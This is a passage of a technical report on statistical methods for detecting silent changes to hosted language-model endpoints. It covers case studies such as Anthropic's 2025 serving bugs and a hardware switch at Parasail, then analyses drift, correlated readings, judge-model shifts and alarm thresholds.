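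Daily sampling lengthens the delay unnecessarily. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and four consecutive hourly checks take four hours. Such a short period would protect less against a few hours of unusual server load, but a user could require the change to persist for 12 or 24 hours and still get the alarm days earlier.

The 0.5 threshold can miss real changes too. Fifty reference samples from a tied prompt rarely split exactly 25 to 25. If 27 are token A and the changed model always outputs A, the distance is 0.46. If it always outputs B, the distance is 0.54. When the changed model always outputs a single token on each of the five prompts, the average distance is therefore about as likely to settle below 0.5 as above it. A replacement model is easier to detect if it outputs tokens the old model never produced, since each distance is then 1.

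At least one of the eight changes was a model replacement. The changelog of Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, shows that the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Two other alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Those hosts may have switched to DeepSeek-V3.1, as Together AI did on 23 January, but another company's changelog is only circumstantial evidence. The remaining five changes have no known explanation.

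B3IT detected eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years, or 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from logprob tracking. The two runs covered different endpoints at different times, and B3IT's was limited to cheap endpoints, so the higher rate doesn't show that B3IT is more sensitive.

### A confirmed hardware switch

A provider has directly confirmed a result from a third monitor, Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and converts the responses into embeddings. It then measures how far each batch is from a baseline batch, calculates a permutation p-value, and accumulates the evidence over successive batches with e-values, the building blocks of an e-process. After an alarm, the latest batch becomes the new baseline.

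In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct in that something had changed, but the confirmation gives no indication that the model's weights changed. A user who cares only about the trained model would count the alarm as false.

In November 2025, the same monitor raised an alarm at nearly every check of DeepInfra's copy of Kimi K2, but it raised none for the copy served by Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra was more likely sending requests to a varying mix of machines than updating the model every few hours. If so, the alarms couldn't be used to date an update.

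Leshin and colleagues publish no false-alarm rate for these live runs. They sensibly use e-values to handle repeated checks, but e-values alone don't guarantee a false-alarm rate. Every p-value between two alarms uses the same baseline batch, so an unusual baseline affects all of them. Their p-value formula can also give exactly zero, which common conversions to e-values turn into infinite evidence.

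### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's trouble in August and September 2025 is a better test case, because the company later published the causes and dates. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three overlapping bugs:

| Bug | Models | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
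| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September at the latest | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | About 25 August to 12 September at the latest | The software sometimes dropped the most likely token |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service the share never exceeded 0.18%. The chance of detecting the bug therefore depended on which service a monitor queried.

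Anthropic had evaluations, safety tests and small trial deployments, but none of them caught the problems. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a faulty step didn't always produce a wrong final answer. The token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were running. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Detailed user reports helped Anthropic isolate the bugs, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). The company has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its production systems.

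### How partial changes dilute the signal

Most of the calculations for altered models assume that every request after the change reaches the new version. Suppose instead that only a fraction $f$ does, and that the new version shifts the mean score by $\Delta$. The overall mean then shifts by only $f\Delta$. The likelihood ratio test's power depends on the number of readings times the square of the shift, so keeping the same power takes $1/f^2$ times as many readings. For the worst hour of the routing error,

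$$\frac{1}{0.16^2}\approx39$$

To detect a shift of one standard deviation with 80% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor needs about 16 readings before the change and 16 after it, if it knows the variance and the date of the change. Partial changes raise that number quickly:

| Share of requests affected | Readings needed on each side | Time at one reading an hour | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected answer |
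|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 16 hours | 1 |
| 16% | 610 | 26 days | 18 |
| 0.8% | 245,000 | 28 years | 373 |
| 0.18% | 4.8 million | 550 years | 1,663 |

The routing error stayed at its peak for only an hour, so no monitor that takes one reading an hour could have caught a moderate shift in the average score, however it calculated its p-values.

The last column shows why some partial changes are still detectable. If an affected answer is unmistakable, such as an English answer containing Thai characters, the monitor needs to detect only one instead of averaging over many. The number of requests needed therefore grows like $1/f$ instead of $1/f^2$. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such checks catch only errors that someone has thought to look for, and a slightly worse answer from a misconfigured server has no such obvious sign.

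Dilution also weakens the alarm rules used on live services. If a change affects 16% of requests, the logprob rule's $S$ reaches 1.0 only if the log probabilities of the affected requests differ from the rest by an average of about 6.25, a factor of roughly 500 in probability.

Routing at Anthropic was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. Readings from one conversation were therefore not independent. A monitor that kept one conversation open could have recorded the full effect in every reading or no effect at all, and more readings would have added little information about the service as a whole. Starting a new conversation for each reading reduces this problem. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one message sent to a wrong server, so the share of users affected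 was much larger than the share of requests.

### Confirmed cases from 2026

A monitor has to send its prompts through the product people use, because some changes don't reach the API. Anthropic reported that the three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 did not affect the API, so logprob tracking or B3IT on the API would have had nothing to detect. Monitoring the API has the same limitation for Grok, the chatbot on X, where users received altered system prompts in three incidents in 2025. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

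The bug that deleted earlier reasoning got past Anthropic's human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers who tried to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find the cause. Opening a fresh session for every test is good practice because it guards against sticky routing, but a monitor that does this would never have triggered the bug.

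The system prompt line that limited answer length had passed several weeks of internal tests with no sign of harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. A short window of outside readings would probably not have revealed a drop that small in four days.

In January, a member of the Claude Code team reported a shorter incident in a Hacker News thread about an outside tracker that tests Claude Code every day. They wrote that the company had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and removed it two days later, but they didn't say how much the fault lowered performance or whether the tracker had detected it.

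One of the creators of SWE-bench, the programming benchmark that the tracker draws on, objected in the same thread that the tracker appeared to run only 50 tasks, once a day. If Claude Code solves about half the tasks, the standard error of a daily score is up to 7 percentage points, so a 10-point fall in one day is weak evidence of a change. Combining two days reduces the standard error only to about 5 points. The critic recommended running 300 tasks, five or ten times a day. Five such runs a day would reduce the standard error to at most 1.3 points, small enough to reveal a 5-point fall on the first day, but would require running 30 times as many tasks.

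The four faults or changes in Claude Code lasted between two and 34 days. If B3IT's four-day rule had been applied to Claude Code instead of the API, it would have missed the two-day fault in January and might have missed the four-day change in April.

### The missing list of true changes

Calculating a monitor's false-alarm rate or miss rate requires a complete list of what changed and when, and no provider has published one for the endpoints in these studies.

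Confirmations only partly establish how accurate the alarms are. One of the eight B3IT alarms is certainly right, so the number of correct alarms is between one and eight. A provider's refusal to comment doesn't make an alarm false. The 37 logprob alarms set an upper limit on that method's false-alarm rate during the run, but the number of missed changes could be any size, because the records don't show changes that caused no alarm.

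A monitor's operator could use changelogs to collect every announced change to the monitored endpoints and count how many caused an alarm. This would give only partial evidence, because announced changes are often replacements of whole models and therefore easier to detect than an unannounced adjustment.

Another option is to run two different monitors on the same endpoints. Suppose one detects ten changes and the other detects eight, with four in common. The second monitor detected 40% of the first one's changes. If its eight detections are also 40% of all changes, that suggests a total of about 20. This estimate assumes that the alarms are correct and that the two monitors miss changes independently. Small changes are hard for both to detect, so the true total would probably be higher. The published runs of logprob tracking and B3IT took place at different times, so they can't be compared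 this way.

Users who host a model themselves can insert changes on known dates. Leshin and colleagues did this on a local endpoint with five kinds of change. Stability Monitor detected four at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A longer experiment could measure both error rates for the changes it includes, but a local server doesn't reproduce the traffic, routing and mix of hardware behind a commercial endpoint.

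## Detecting a change when the baseline drifts

Readings from a live endpoint can move even when the provider hasn't changed the model. Other customers' traffic rises and falls, users ask new questions, and the AI model that grades the answers may be updated. *Change-Point Problems* (2011) describes the standard problem as finding out whether a usually constant property has changed abruptly, which does not allow for such movement. A drifting baseline violates the assumptions of both Barnett's p-value, which assumes a constant mean and independent noise before the change, and permutation tests, which assume that every ordering of the readings is equally likely.

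### Where the drift comes from

Server load changes batch sizes, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how batch size affects the rounding in a model's arithmetic. When Yuan varied the batch size, the probability of the most likely token typically moved by 0.002 to 0.005 in BF16 and by less than 0.001 in FP16. Shifts this small often leave the chosen token and the model's accuracy unchanged, but they add noise to a logprob monitor.

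Load also follows a daily and weekly cycle. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that requests through a Chinese routing service were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and peaked between 3 and 4 p.m., Beijing time. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to one hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. They found similar cycles, and for many models busy periods tended to follow busy periods. Neither study measured whether the models' answers changed with load.

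In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term trend, but they attributed 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms. Together, these rhythms moved the score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1.

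This evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies at the 5% level, so about four would pass by chance, and six did. Ordinary variation between answers also explains nearly all of the total variance, which leaves little room for a rhythm. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers from a stable model would have a variance of $0.260^2/10=0.0068$. The six reported peaks add up to 0.0014, and if that is 20.3% of the total, the total is 0.0069. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1's average results on a data analysis task stayed fairly stable over five days, although it responded faster at the weekend. Time of day could plausibly affect quality, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

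The date has a better-documented effect. Some providers insert the current date into the system prompt, where API users can't see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight models with every date in 2024, varying only the date. Between the best and worst dates, accuracy differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on maths problems. These are extremes over a whole year, so two typical days differ by much less. For one model on one multiple-choice test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average accuracy, compared with 0.61% across batch sizes and 0.48% across three types of GPU.

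Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found the effect in a commercial model when they tested a fixed version of GPT-5.1 for a week in December 2025. Its scores varied by up to 4% from day to day, but two runs on the same date always gave identical scores. They found no consistent trend over the year, so the date acts like random noise that changes only at midnight.

Changes in user prompts affect a monitor that scores real traffic, for example by counting refusals or measuring answer length. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to under 100 within a year, and newer users sent longer prompts. Some of the decline in answer length probably came from a shift towards different models, since the figures cover the whole platform. A threefold decline spread evenly over a year is about 0.3% a day, which is too small to notice from one day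 to the next but obvious after a few months.

Many monitors use a second language model, called a judge, to score the answers, and judges change too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to older and newer versions of three open-weight judges. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5. With a known baseline, a monitor would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size at the 5% level after about 87 answers, and the shift would look like an improvement in the product. Gemma 4 gave scores 0.30 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 on a specially built set of proposals, but only 0.11 lower on a wider set, which was not a statistically significant difference.

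The average score can also hide a judge's failure to distinguish between answers. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. A monitor using this judge could miss a serious decline, because worse answers would barely change the scores. On code reviews, the same version's scores still separated good work from bad, so users need to test a new judge on the kind of material it will score.

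### Correlated readings

If load stays high for hours, neighbouring readings resemble each other. Suppose that each reading has a correlation of $\rho$ with the next one, and that readings $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$. The average of $n$ readings then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

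where the approximation holds for large $n$. With $\rho=0.5$, the last factor is 3, so the average varies $\sqrt3$ times as much as the test assumes. A nominal 5% test rejects when the average is more than 1.96 assumed standard errors from the baseline. That is only $1.96/\sqrt3=1.13$ actual standard errors, which an unchanged endpoint exceeds 26% of the time. At a nominal rate of 1 in 14,000, the actual rate is about 1 in 46.

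The false-alarm rate rises somewhat less with shorter windows, because they contain fewer pairs of neighbouring readings. For a nominal 5% test, the actual rate is 24% with 24 readings, 20% with six and 15% with three.

Barnett's test combines several features, which makes the problem worse. With five features, a long baseline and a search over the last six readings, the 5% threshold is 14.7. If each feature has a lag-one correlation of 0.5, the statistic for a change just before those six readings is distributed as 2.34 times a chi-squared variable. It exceeds 14.7 about 28% of the time, and testing the other five possible change points raises the false alarm rate further.

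A hidden date creates a different pattern of correlation, because all 24 hourly readings from one day share the same date effect. If that effect accounts for 10% of the variance of hourly readings, the day's average has $1+23\times0.1=3.3$ times the variance that independent readings would give. A nominal 5% test then raises a false alarm about 28% of the time. Shuffling hourly readings between days doesn't help, because it breaks up the groups that cause the extra variation.

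### Slow drift and the length of the window

With steady drift, the mean itself moves. Suppose it rises by $d$ standard deviations per reading, and a monitor compares the averages of two adjacent windows of $w$ readings. The centres of the windows are $w$ readings apart, so the expected difference is $dw$. The standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{2/w}$ if the noise is independent. Dividing one by the other gives the expected z-score:

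$$z_{\text{drift}}=\frac{d\,w^{3/2}}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_{\text{jump}}=\Delta\sqrt{\frac{w}{2}}$$

The second formula applies to a sudden jump of $\Delta$ standard deviations exactly between the two windows. For a drift of 0.02 and a jump of 1:

| Readings per window | Expected z from drift | False alarms at the 5% level | Expected z from jump | Jumps detected at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
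| 6 | 0.2 | 5.5% | 1.7 | 41% |
| 24 | 1.7 | 38% | 3.5 | 93% |
| 96 | 13 | almost 100% | 6.9 | almost 100% |

The drift score grows with the 3/2 power of the window length, while the jump score grows with its square root. Beyond 50 readings, this drift produces a larger difference than the jump. Drift barely affects windows of six readings, but they miss more than half of the jumps. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, they detect only about 1% of jumps.

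A short search gives less protection against drift when the baseline is long. Barnett's test checks for a change among the last few readings, but compares them with the average of all earlier readings. In a record of 100 readings, the centre of the last six is 50 readings after the centre of the first 94. A drift of 0.02 standard deviations per reading therefore makes the two averages differ by one standard deviation, which gives an expected z-score of 2.4. If five features drift at that rate, the five-feature test raises an alarm more than nine times in ten. Limiting the baseline to the 24 readings before the last six lowers the expected z-score for one feature to 0.7.

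Daily cycles can also cause false alarms on short windows. Suppose hourly readings follow a smooth daily wave that spans one standard deviation from trough to peak. Two adjacent six-hour windows then have an expected z-score of up to 1.1, and at the worst time of day a 5% test raises a false alarm 20% of the time. Two adjacent 24-hour windows each cover the full daily cycle, so the wave cancels out. A difference between weekdays and weekends would remain.

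### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

*Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) tested a way to tell whether a product's average score fell because the product got worse or because the judge got stricter. The method runs one e-process for the product and another for the judge.

For the product, a cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample of them (30% in the main experiments). The e-process tests whether quality has dropped by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least one combination of topic and scoring criterion.

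The second e-process needs anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. There were 200 in the main experiments. After every five answers from the product, the strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again. If its score is $y$ and the human score is $h$, the monitor calculates

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

and compares it with $g_0$, the average of $g$ over all anchors for the original judge. One bettor multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda(g-g_0)$ and gains if the judge becomes more lenient. Another multiplies its wealth by $1-\lambda(g-g_0)$ and gains if the judge becomes stricter. With five scoring criteria there are ten bettors, and the anchor alarm sounds when any of them turns 1 unit into 100. The probability that an unchanged judge ever causes this alarm is at most 10%.

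A worse product can't move the anchors, because neither the stored answers nor the human scores change. A changed judge, however, can set off both alarms. Li therefore adds a guard window of $W$ answers and applies the following rule:

- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or no more than $W$ answers after it, the verdict is "judge".
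- If the product alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within $W$ answers, the verdict is "system", meaning that the product changed.

If the product and the judge change together, the correct verdict under this rule is still "judge". The user then has to recalibrate the judge before checking the product.

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant answers, and on TL;DR, a collection of summaries. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 answers. Any change came at answer 300. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. One change replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The other gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and all of them by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. Both are real differences between judges, but Li introduced them, so they weren't unannounced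 changes by a provider.

The anchor process detected the switch to the more lenient judge model in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams and in 50 of the 60 TL;DR streams. The median delay was about 500 answers on HelpSteer2, or roughly 100 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 answers, it detected only 7% of the switches in each collection. The method never attributed this change to the product, but that is a weak test because the product monitor detects only falling scores, and the new judge raised them.

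The stricter prompt is a better test because it makes the product look worse. Li ran 120 streams per collection with the stricter prompt, and in half of them the product also really declined. With a guard window of 50 answers, the method wrongly returned "system" in 29 of the HelpSteer2 streams. Widening the window to 300 reduced this to 10. On TL;DR, where the shift was larger, the number fell from 5 to 0. A wider window delays every "system" verdict, but it didn't increase the number of false "judge" verdicts.

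Li also compared three ways of watching the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test repeats a 5% test after every new score. Page-Hinkley is a running total similar to CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 unchanged streams to give a 10% false-alarm rate. The first figure in each cell is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR:

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Lenient model detected | Strict prompt detected | Median delay for strict prompt |
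|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 138 / 72 answers |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 530 / 248 answers |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 370 / 205 answers |

The z-test reacted fastest, but on HelpSteer2 it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams. These early alarms account for all of its missed detections. The e-process best combined few false alarms with many detections. Its 3% false-alarm rate comes from only 2 of 60 streams, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The mathematical guarantee is therefore stronger evidence than the count.

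None of these false alarms came from drift. Li drew the items in each stream at random from a fixed collection, so unchanged streams had no cycles or trends. The z-test failed because it ran so many times. The study shows that anchors can separate two abrupt changes, but it doesn't show how the method performs with a judge whose scores vary with server load or the date.

Anchors also need to have human scores that remain a good standard and to resemble the product's current answers. Gemma's larger shift on Zhang and Yang's constructed set shows that unusual anchors can exaggerate a change. Zhang and Yang suggest using about 200 scores to diagnose what has gone wrong with a new judge. If only the average has moved, the user can recalibrate the scores. If the ranking has changed, the user needs to score the old items again. If nearly all the scores are the same, the user shouldn't use the judge.

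### What each remedy assumes

Fixed prompts remove drift caused by users, but only if the whole prompt is fixed, and a hidden date changes part of it every day. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt template or keeping it constant, which is easy on a self-hosted model but often impossible through an API. Fixed prompts don't remove the effects of load or hardware, and they can miss changes that affect only other prompts.

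A control endpoint is a second endpoint that receives the same prompts at the same times. The monitor subtracts the control's readings from those of the endpoint under test, which removes any drift that affects both equally. If the two sets of readings have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, their difference has variance $2(1-r)\sigma^2$. Subtraction therefore reduces the noise only if $r$ is above 0.5. If the readings are uncorrelated, subtraction doubles the variance, and the monitor needs twice as many readings to detect the same change.

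A good control model is hard to find. Another model from the same provider may run on the same servers, but the provider could update both at once, and a change in the control alone would also cause an alarm. A model on the user's own computer stays fixed but doesn't share the provider's load. Neither is likely to cancel the effect of a hidden date. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pairs of models, a given date moved both accuracies in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

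A statistical model that allows for correlated noise can correct the variance if the monitor knows the correlation. Even with this correction, a long series with a lag-one correlation of 0.5 contains only as much information about its mean as a third as many independent readings. The monitor also has to estimate the correlation, and with 30 readings it could easily get 0.3 when the true value is 0.5. A large-window test that used that estimate would have a false-alarm rate of 12% instead of the intended 5%.

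If the drift is a straight line, the monitor can estimate its slope along with the jump. This loses little information about the jump when the change is recent. If the last fraction $f$ of a long record comes after the change, estimating the slope removes a share $3f(1-f)$ of that information. The share is 17% for six new readings out of 100, and 75% for a change in the middle, since a gradual rise and a jump halfway through look alike. The drift has to stay straight over the whole record, so the method doesn't suit a daily cycle.

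A wandering mean is harder to deal with. Suppose the mean takes an independent random step before each reading, with a standard deviation of $s$ times the ordinary noise. The difference between two adjacent window averages then has a variance of about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{2}{w}+\frac{2ws^2}{3}\right)$$

Longer windows reduce the first term but increase the second. With $s=0.1$, the best window has about 17 readings, and a jump of one standard deviation gives an expected z-score of 2.1. The best possible weighting of past and future readings raises this only to 2.2. An alarm threshold of 1 in 14,000 requires a z-score of nearly 4, so a monitor will usually miss this jump no matter how many readings it collects.

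Recalibration replaces the theoretical threshold with one based on past data. The monitor calculates its statistic on many earlier windows and raises an alarm only when the new value is unusually large by comparison. This accounts for cycles and correlation without a formula for them. It assumes that the past windows contain no real changes and that the baseline will keep drifting as it did before.

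It also needs a long history to support a strict threshold. A p-value of 1 in 14,000 requires 13,999 comparable past values. If each comes from a separate pair of 24-hour windows, collecting them takes 77 years on one endpoint. Overlapping windows give more values, but those values share much of the same information. Pooling 189 endpoints, the number Chauvin and colleagues tracked, would shorten this to about five months, but only if their noise is similar enough to combine.

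### When the baseline absorbs the change

A monitor can also keep updating its baseline so that slow drift never builds up, but the baseline may then follow a harmful change too. If a model's quality falls by 0.005 standard deviations an hour, it will be down 3.6 standard deviations after 30 days, which users would notice. A comparison of adjacent 24-hour windows would have an expected z-score of only 0.4 throughout the decline, so it would probably never raise a strict alarm.

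A sudden change can disappear too. If the monitor moves its baseline 5% of the way towards each new reading, half of the gap opened by the change is gone after 14 readings and 90% after 45. An alarm that doesn't sound early therefore probably never will. A smaller update keeps the change visible for longer, but it also lets more harmless drift build up between the baseline and the current readings.

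Martin and colleagues add each new day to the record and test again. Once the record reaches 15 days, they search only the last seven for a change, so a change that goes undetected for longer than that becomes part of the baseline. After an alarm, their monitor deletes the days before the detected change and collects a new baseline starting on the day of the change, which prevents one change from causing repeated alarms. But each new baseline needs seven days, and the next test needs at least two more, so a second change soon after the first could become part of the new baseline. A false alarm causes the same delay, because the monitor deletes a good baseline and has to collect another.

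Keeping the original baseline forever avoids absorption, but with enough data the test will raise an alarm over a difference that no user would notice. The usual null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, which is almost never exactly true on a live service. Suppose new hardware shifts a score by 0.05 standard deviations. If an e-process makes the best possible bet, the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of $0.05^2/2=0.00125$ per reading. Its wealth therefore grows from 1 to 20 after about 2,400 readings, or 100 days of hourly checks. The resulting alarm isn't false under the definition, since the distribution has changed, but the user has no reason to act on it.

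Li's anchor process has an exact null of this kind. The experiments used stored scores from the original judge, so the baseline $g_0$ contained no error. A live judge can give the same anchor a slightly different score each time. If those scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 200 anchors is typically off by 0.007. If the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.25, an efficient bettor would need about 11,500 anchor scores to turn that error into an alarm. The error is therefore harmless in a stream of 1,200 answers, but a product with heavy traffic would eventually collect enough scores to trigger an alarm without any change in the judge. A tolerance like the one in Li's product monitor would prevent this.

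A monitor can use both a short comparison with recent readings and a fixed baseline with a tolerance, because the two checks fail in different ways. The short comparison detects jumps, and the fixed baseline detects gradual drift once the total exceeds the tolerance. The two checks must share the permitted false-alarm rate.

### Which parts of the short-window p-value survive

Barnett's method calculates the probability that the largest of several related statistics is at least as high as the observed value. The same idea applies when noise is correlated, because a monitor can simulate correlated series and calculate the same maximum. For five features and six positions, with a lag-one correlation of 0.5 and a long, stable baseline, the correct 5% threshold is between 26 and 36, compared with 14.7 for independent readings.

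The ready-made p-values aren't valid when the baseline drifts, because they use a chi-squared distribution that is correct only if the readings are independent. The formula for the correlations between positions relies on the same assumption. The long baseline also can't be used unless the monitor removes the drift first. Adding more features doesn't help, because the statistic adds up drift across features just as it adds up a real change.

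A short baseline of 24 or 30 readings is too small to estimate the noise reliably. The monitor can instead estimate the mean from the last day and the variance from a much longer record of differences between neighbouring short windows, in which slow drift nearly cancels out. This works if the noise variance stays constant while the mean moves.

The resulting test can detect only large jumps. With 24 baseline readings, six new ones, a known change date and a threshold of 1 in 14,000, a jump in one feature has to be about 1.8 standard deviations to have an even chance of triggering an alarm. If the readings have a lag-one correlation of 0.5, the jump has to be about 2.8 standard deviations.
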